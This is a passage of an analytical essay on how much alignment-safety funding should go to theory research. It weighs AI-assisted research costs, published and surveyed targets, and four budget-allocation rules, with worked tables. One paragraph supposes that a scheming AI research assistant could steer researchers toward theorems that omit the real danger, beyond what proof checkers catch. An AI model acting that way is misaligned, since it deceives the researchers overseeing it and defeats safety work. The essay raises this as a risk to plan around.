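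That problem came with an exact statement, and Resolution notes that AI had such successes by running unattended on many well-defined problems. Alignment theorists often have to work out what the statement should be. Resolution therefore expects its own work to look more like ordinary programming with AI, in which people and machines take turns and gradually build something large. It adds that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the best human researchers' judgement about what to prove.

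MIRI's work on the off switch illustrates the difference. A computer could instantly confirm that compensation makes an agent indifferent to the switch, but someone still has to notice that the theorem doesn't cover the new machines the agent builds.

AI may also help with the choosing. RESI plans to use it to suggest ideas and stress-test definitions, as well as to write and check proofs. Resolution wants to gather data as its experts work, to improve models' judgement about research.

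But Resolution warns that some mistakes are very hard to catch when research relies on this kind of judgement. Although a computer can reject a faulty proof at once, people may take years to notice that a sound theorem answers the wrong question.

The effect on critical mass depends on how much of the work consists of choosing. Suppose choosing what to prove accounts for a fraction c of a programme's cost, and AI makes everything else k times cheaper. The cost then falls to

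c + (1 − c)/k

of its original level. If the programme would have needed at least $500 million without AI, its new minimum is as follows.

| Share of the cost spent on choosing | Everything else is ten times cheaper | Everything else is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $95 million | $50 million |
| 30% | $185 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $275 million | $250 million |

AI labour could bring a programme of Resolution's size above the minimum, but only if human judgement was a fairly small part of the original cost. If that share were only 10 percent, Resolution's $160 million would easily be enough. At 30 percent, it would be enough only if AI made the rest at least 35 times cheaper, and at 50 percent it would fall short even if the proofs were free.

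Choosing among results may also become more expensive when AI produces far more of them for people to judge. Resolution plans to test ideas with both theory and experiments. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 ideas are good, and each test passes all the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones. The first test leaves 180 bad ideas, and a second, independent test reduces them to 36. But if both tests rely on the same mistaken definition of safety, the second may remove almost none of those 180.

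Resolution expresses uncertainty about whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not scheming. If alignment is hard, they might be. A proof checker can catch an invalid proof from a hostile AI, but it can't detect whether the AI has steered researchers towards a theorem that leaves out the real danger. A programme meant to help when AI can't be trusted therefore needs people who can choose its problems without relying on AI.

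A theory programme hiring today therefore needs fewer people whose main skill is proving theorems that others have stated. It needs more people who can judge which theorems would matter, as well as engineers to run the AI systems. People with that judgement are already very scarce. Resolution says that researchers develop it through long experience and intensive mentoring, but the organisation doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need much mentoring. It can probably reach 40 staff by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, but a programme several times larger would have to train its own.

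## What share of safety funding should theory get?

Almost nobody has proposed a specific share. The only explicit targets seem to come from a website written largely by AI, and two recent surveys that might have supplied better ones didn't include the question. A funder therefore needs a rule for turning beliefs about alignment into a budget. For the same beliefs, theory's share ranges from zero to half under four plausible rules.

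### Published targets

The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on risks to humanity's future, puts alignment theory at 10 percent of an assumed $500 million in safety funding and recommends raising that share to 20 percent. Its creator has described the site as a "somewhat opinionated" experiment written entirely by language models, in which a basic page costs about $3–6 to add.

The 10 percent is a fair guess if "alignment theory" means all mathematical safety work, since $50 million is close to the $40 million in grants that Nadeau counted. It is too high for worst-case theory alone. The recommended 20 percent is harder to assess, because people with different beliefs about alignment could arrive at it.

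An older copy of another page on the site, *Safety Research Allocation Model*, gives a reason to distrust the site's percentages, because its figures can't all describe the same budget. It puts corrigibility research at 3 percent of funding and recommends 10 percent, a gap of $50 million. If seven percentage points are worth $50 million, the total is about $714 million. But it also puts current corrigibility spending below $15 million, which at 3 percent implies a total below $500 million. Its figures for research on how AI systems interact (5 percent, and less than $20 million) imply a total below $400 million.

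The credit line under the table cites only research priorities from the Future of Humanity Institute and "expert elicitation", which isn't enough to recompute the targets. According to the page, the world has fewer than ten corrigibility researchers, and the subject needs an estimated $50–70 million a year. That is more than $5 million per researcher, so the target makes sense only as a plan to recruit many more people. Unless someone produces the calculations behind them, the targets of 10 percent for corrigibility and 20 percent for theory don't deserve much weight.

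No major funder seems to have published a target for theory, though researchers have offered general advice. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, wanted different teams to work under different assumptions, because some of the research will turn out to be useless and variety makes it more likely that somebody is right. This argument supports having a mix of research but doesn't establish what the mix should be.

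Another researcher expects the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, whether measured by hours or by credit for the risk removed. If "vast majority" means about 90 percent, theory would get about 10 percent of the hours. Its share of the money could be much lower. If a theorist costs $250,000 a year and an experimenter costs $1 million including computing, a field with 10 percent theorists would spend less than 3 percent of its money on them.

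### What the surveys asked

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety work between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025, *Expert Survey*). Respondents picked the subjects they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Each area's promise score was the product of its two average ratings.

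The survey therefore covered theory, but not its share of funding. The table below shows the areas closest to the subject, with their ranks by promise among the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

| Area | Importance | Progress from $10 million | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
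| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 | 3.29 | 50 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 71 |
| Control theory | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 76 |

Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is the closest match to agent foundations. The 11 respondents who rated it were only slightly positive about what $10 million would achieve. They had all chosen theory as a subject they knew, so hostility to the field probably doesn't explain the score. Debate and eliciting latent knowledge scored higher, and respondents rated both as important.

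An area's label also seems to affect its rank. Developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal workings form during training, came 50th, while the study of loss landscapes came last. Learning theorists like those at Timaeus work on both. But only three people rated loss landscapes, and different people rated different areas, so small differences in rank mean little.

The survey's wording also worked against research funded as a hedge. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy could reasonably rate embedded agency as unimportant and still want to fund some of it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term research and anything that needs more than $10 million. They list eliciting latent knowledge among eight areas that respondents considered highly important but hard to advance with that sum, and suggest that such areas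 need larger programmes lasting several years. Someone who believes in critical mass would expect this result, but respondents would also rate a problem as hard to advance if no amount of money could solve it, and nobody asked them what $100 million would do.

Turning the scores into shares would be a mistake, because the result would depend on how the survey groups research areas. Dividing money in proportion to promise would give the six areas in the survey's theory category about 6 percent of the total. If the survey had treated those six as one area, theory would get about 1 percent.

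In February 2026, a survey asked 59 AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risk whether the community should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources towards addressing various dangers. It did not ask about theory. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), AI takeover through misalignment averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less, while the danger of people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

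The leaders could also choose up to three of 14 fields as most needing a significant increase. Technical safety came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. It was a single option, so the answers don't show how to divide its funding between theory and experiments. But if funders responded by moving money from technical work to policy, theory's share of total safety funding would fall.

A critic of the survey noted that some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed sum, while others imagined the whole field growing. The organisers also chose the attendees, some of whom had read essays about AI-assisted seizures of power before answering. The results are therefore better evidence of what one influential group wanted than of where additional funding would do the most good.

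### Four ways to choose a share

One simple rule is to match theory's share of the budget to the probability of a hard world, so a funder who puts that probability at 20 percent gives theory 20 percent. This is easy to explain, but it resembles a well-known mistake in guessing games. If a weighted coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, a player who always guesses heads will be right 80 percent of the time, but guessing tails on a random fifth of the tosses lowers that to 68 percent.

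Splitting a budget can be best, unlike splitting guesses, because each extra dollar usually does less good than the one before. But special conditions are needed for theory's best share to equal the probability that prosaic methods fail. The rule also doesn't depend on whether theorists have any useful ideas. If prosaic methods were certain to fail, it would give theory the entire budget, even if theory were hopeless and a campaign to stop AI development had some hope of working.

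In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed that the organisation put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than everything behind its favourite. By a worldview he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping poor people, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes.

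His argument depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that for causes like AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant does 5 units of good under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. One such grant to each does 14 units of good in total. Giving all the money to the best one only doubles its 5 units to 10. A funder who doesn't mind risk should therefore spread the money, even though one worldview looks five times better than the rest.

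Karnofsky limited the advice to large funders who are very uncertain, and did not think it made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year. He also argued from fairness that people with different values, who did not yet know which of them would be rich, might agree that whoever turned out to be rich should spend something on what the others cared about most.

Theorists and prosaic researchers mostly want the same outcome and disagree about how to get it, so the fairness argument doesn't carry over well to alignment. The remaining argument, from diminishing returns, may not apply either. One interpretability researcher has suggested that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature, which is very hard to achieve. If so, the last dollars spent on an approach reduce the risk more than the first, and it would be better to fund only the most promising approach.

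The approach also has no formula for dividing money, though Karnofsky said explicitly that it did not mean dividing it evenly. His 2018 *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* proposed weighing each worldview by how likely it is, how much is at stake if it is right, and possible "fairness agreements" between worldviews. An AI takeover would be about equally bad whether alignment was easy or hard, so theory's share would depend mainly on probability and would again be about 20 percent. A more generous version would divide the money evenly until theory reached strongly diminishing returns.

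Karnofsky was more specific about staff, and saw a huge benefit in having one person work full time on each cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give informed feedback. This may be more useful advice for funding theory than any percentage, because Open Philanthropy's grants seem to have depended heavily on whether somebody there could judge the research.

Economists would usually tell a funder to keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each kind of work does equal good. This rule accounts for how much theory can achieve, and it produces the shares worked out earlier from the weights of theory and prosaic work. But the answer depends on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured. Take a 20 percent chance of a hard world, and suppose money is as useful to theory there as it is to prosaic work in an easy one. If every doubling of the budget adds the same amount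 of good, theory should get 20 percent. If ten times the money always does twice as much good, theory should get 12 percent. If returns don't diminish at all, it should get nothing.

A minimum programme size causes a worse problem, because the first dollar spent on theory achieves nothing on its own. A funder who compares only the value of the next dollar will therefore never start, however large the budget. The funder has to compare whole programmes instead, which means estimating what a large theory effort would achieve before anyone has seen one.

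The last option is to fund a fixed minimum programme whatever the total budget. This fits the idea of insurance best, because it starts from what theory needs rather than from what is left over. However, nobody knows how large the minimum is, and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of several. Funding it could also take most of a small budget away from work that is more likely to matter, while a large funder following this rule would stop just as extra money began to be useful.

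### Two budgets compared

To compare the rules, suppose a funder gives the hard world a 20 percent probability and believes theory needs at least $50 million a year, roughly what Resolution would spend if its $160 million lasted three years. Below that minimum, theory achieves nothing. At $50 million it raises the chance of success in a hard world by 10 percentage points, and each further doubling adds another 10. Each doubling of spending on prosaic work raises the chance of success in an easy world by 10 points. The example assumes, for now, that nobody else funds either kind of work.

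For worldview diversification, the table uses the more generous version, which splits funding evenly until theory reaches $100 million a year. Each effect is the percentage-point change in the overall chance of success compared with spending everything on prosaic work.

| Rule | Theory's money from $100 million | Effect | Theory's money from $1 billion | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the probability | $20 million (20%) | −2.6 | $200 million (20%) | +3.4 |
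| Diversify between worldviews | $50 million (50%) | −6.0 | $100 million (10%) | +2.8 |
| Equalise the last dollar, comparing whole programmes | $0 | 0 | $200 million (20%) | +3.4 |
| Fund the minimum programme | $50 million (50%) | −6.0 | $50 million (5%) | +1.4 |

With a budget of $1 billion, a 20 percent share funds theory at four times its minimum. That adds 30 points in a hard world, or 6 points overall. Prosaic work loses a fifth of its money, which lowers the overall figure by 2.6 points, so the net gain is 3.4 points. With $100 million, the same share funds less than half of the minimum theory programme. Theory then adds nothing, and the cut to prosaic work leaves a net loss of 2.6 points.

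A 5 percent share funds a complete minimum programme if total safety funding is $1 billion, but only a tenth of one if the total is $100 million, so a target share is incomplete without a total. On these assumptions, the best share for theory is zero until the total reaches about $305 million, when it jumps to 20 percent.

The value of a theory budget depends on its size relative to the minimum. If theory needed only $5 million a year, a 20 percent share would do as much good at a total of $100 million as it does in the $1 billion column. Someone who recommends 20 percent at every total is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the minimum is small.

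Funding the minimum programme does worst at $100 million because it halves the money for prosaic work. At that total it does only as well as the even split, and it would be worthwhile only if the hard world were more likely than the easy one. At $1 billion the minimum programme is cheap. It uses a quarter as much theory money as the best split and achieves about two-fifths as much. A funder who is unsure about the other estimates might reasonably settle for that.

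### When other people are paying too

Under the same assumptions, suppose other funders already spend $900 million a year and a new funder arrives with $100 million. The best theory budget for the whole field is $200 million, so the new funder's best contribution to theory depends on how close the others' theory spending already is to that amount.

| What others spend on theory | What the new funder should give theory | Field's theory total |
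| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 million | $100 million | $140 million |
| $150 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $250 million | $0 | $250 million |

Theory should therefore get all, half or none of the same $100 million. If this funder were alone, theory should get none, since $100 million cannot support both a useful theory programme and enough prosaic work. In the first row, even a small donor could do a lot of good, because another $10 million would bring theory up to its minimum if all the money went to the same programme.

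The table also assumes that other funders won't react. If a large funder responds to a new $50 million for theory by moving $50 million of its own from theory to prosaic work, theory's total stays the same. A donor who wants to raise that total has to find out what the large funders plan to do, and preferably agree on a plan with them.

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, at about $53 million a year, would by itself take theory funding just past the assumed minimum. If half of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's main funders expected to give in 2026 went to alignment research, a 20 percent share for theory would be $185 million, about three and a half times Resolution's yearly spending. A donor who accepts these assumptions should still want to add to theory funding, but one who thinks the minimum is several hundred million dollars a year should do so only as part of a much larger joint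 effort.
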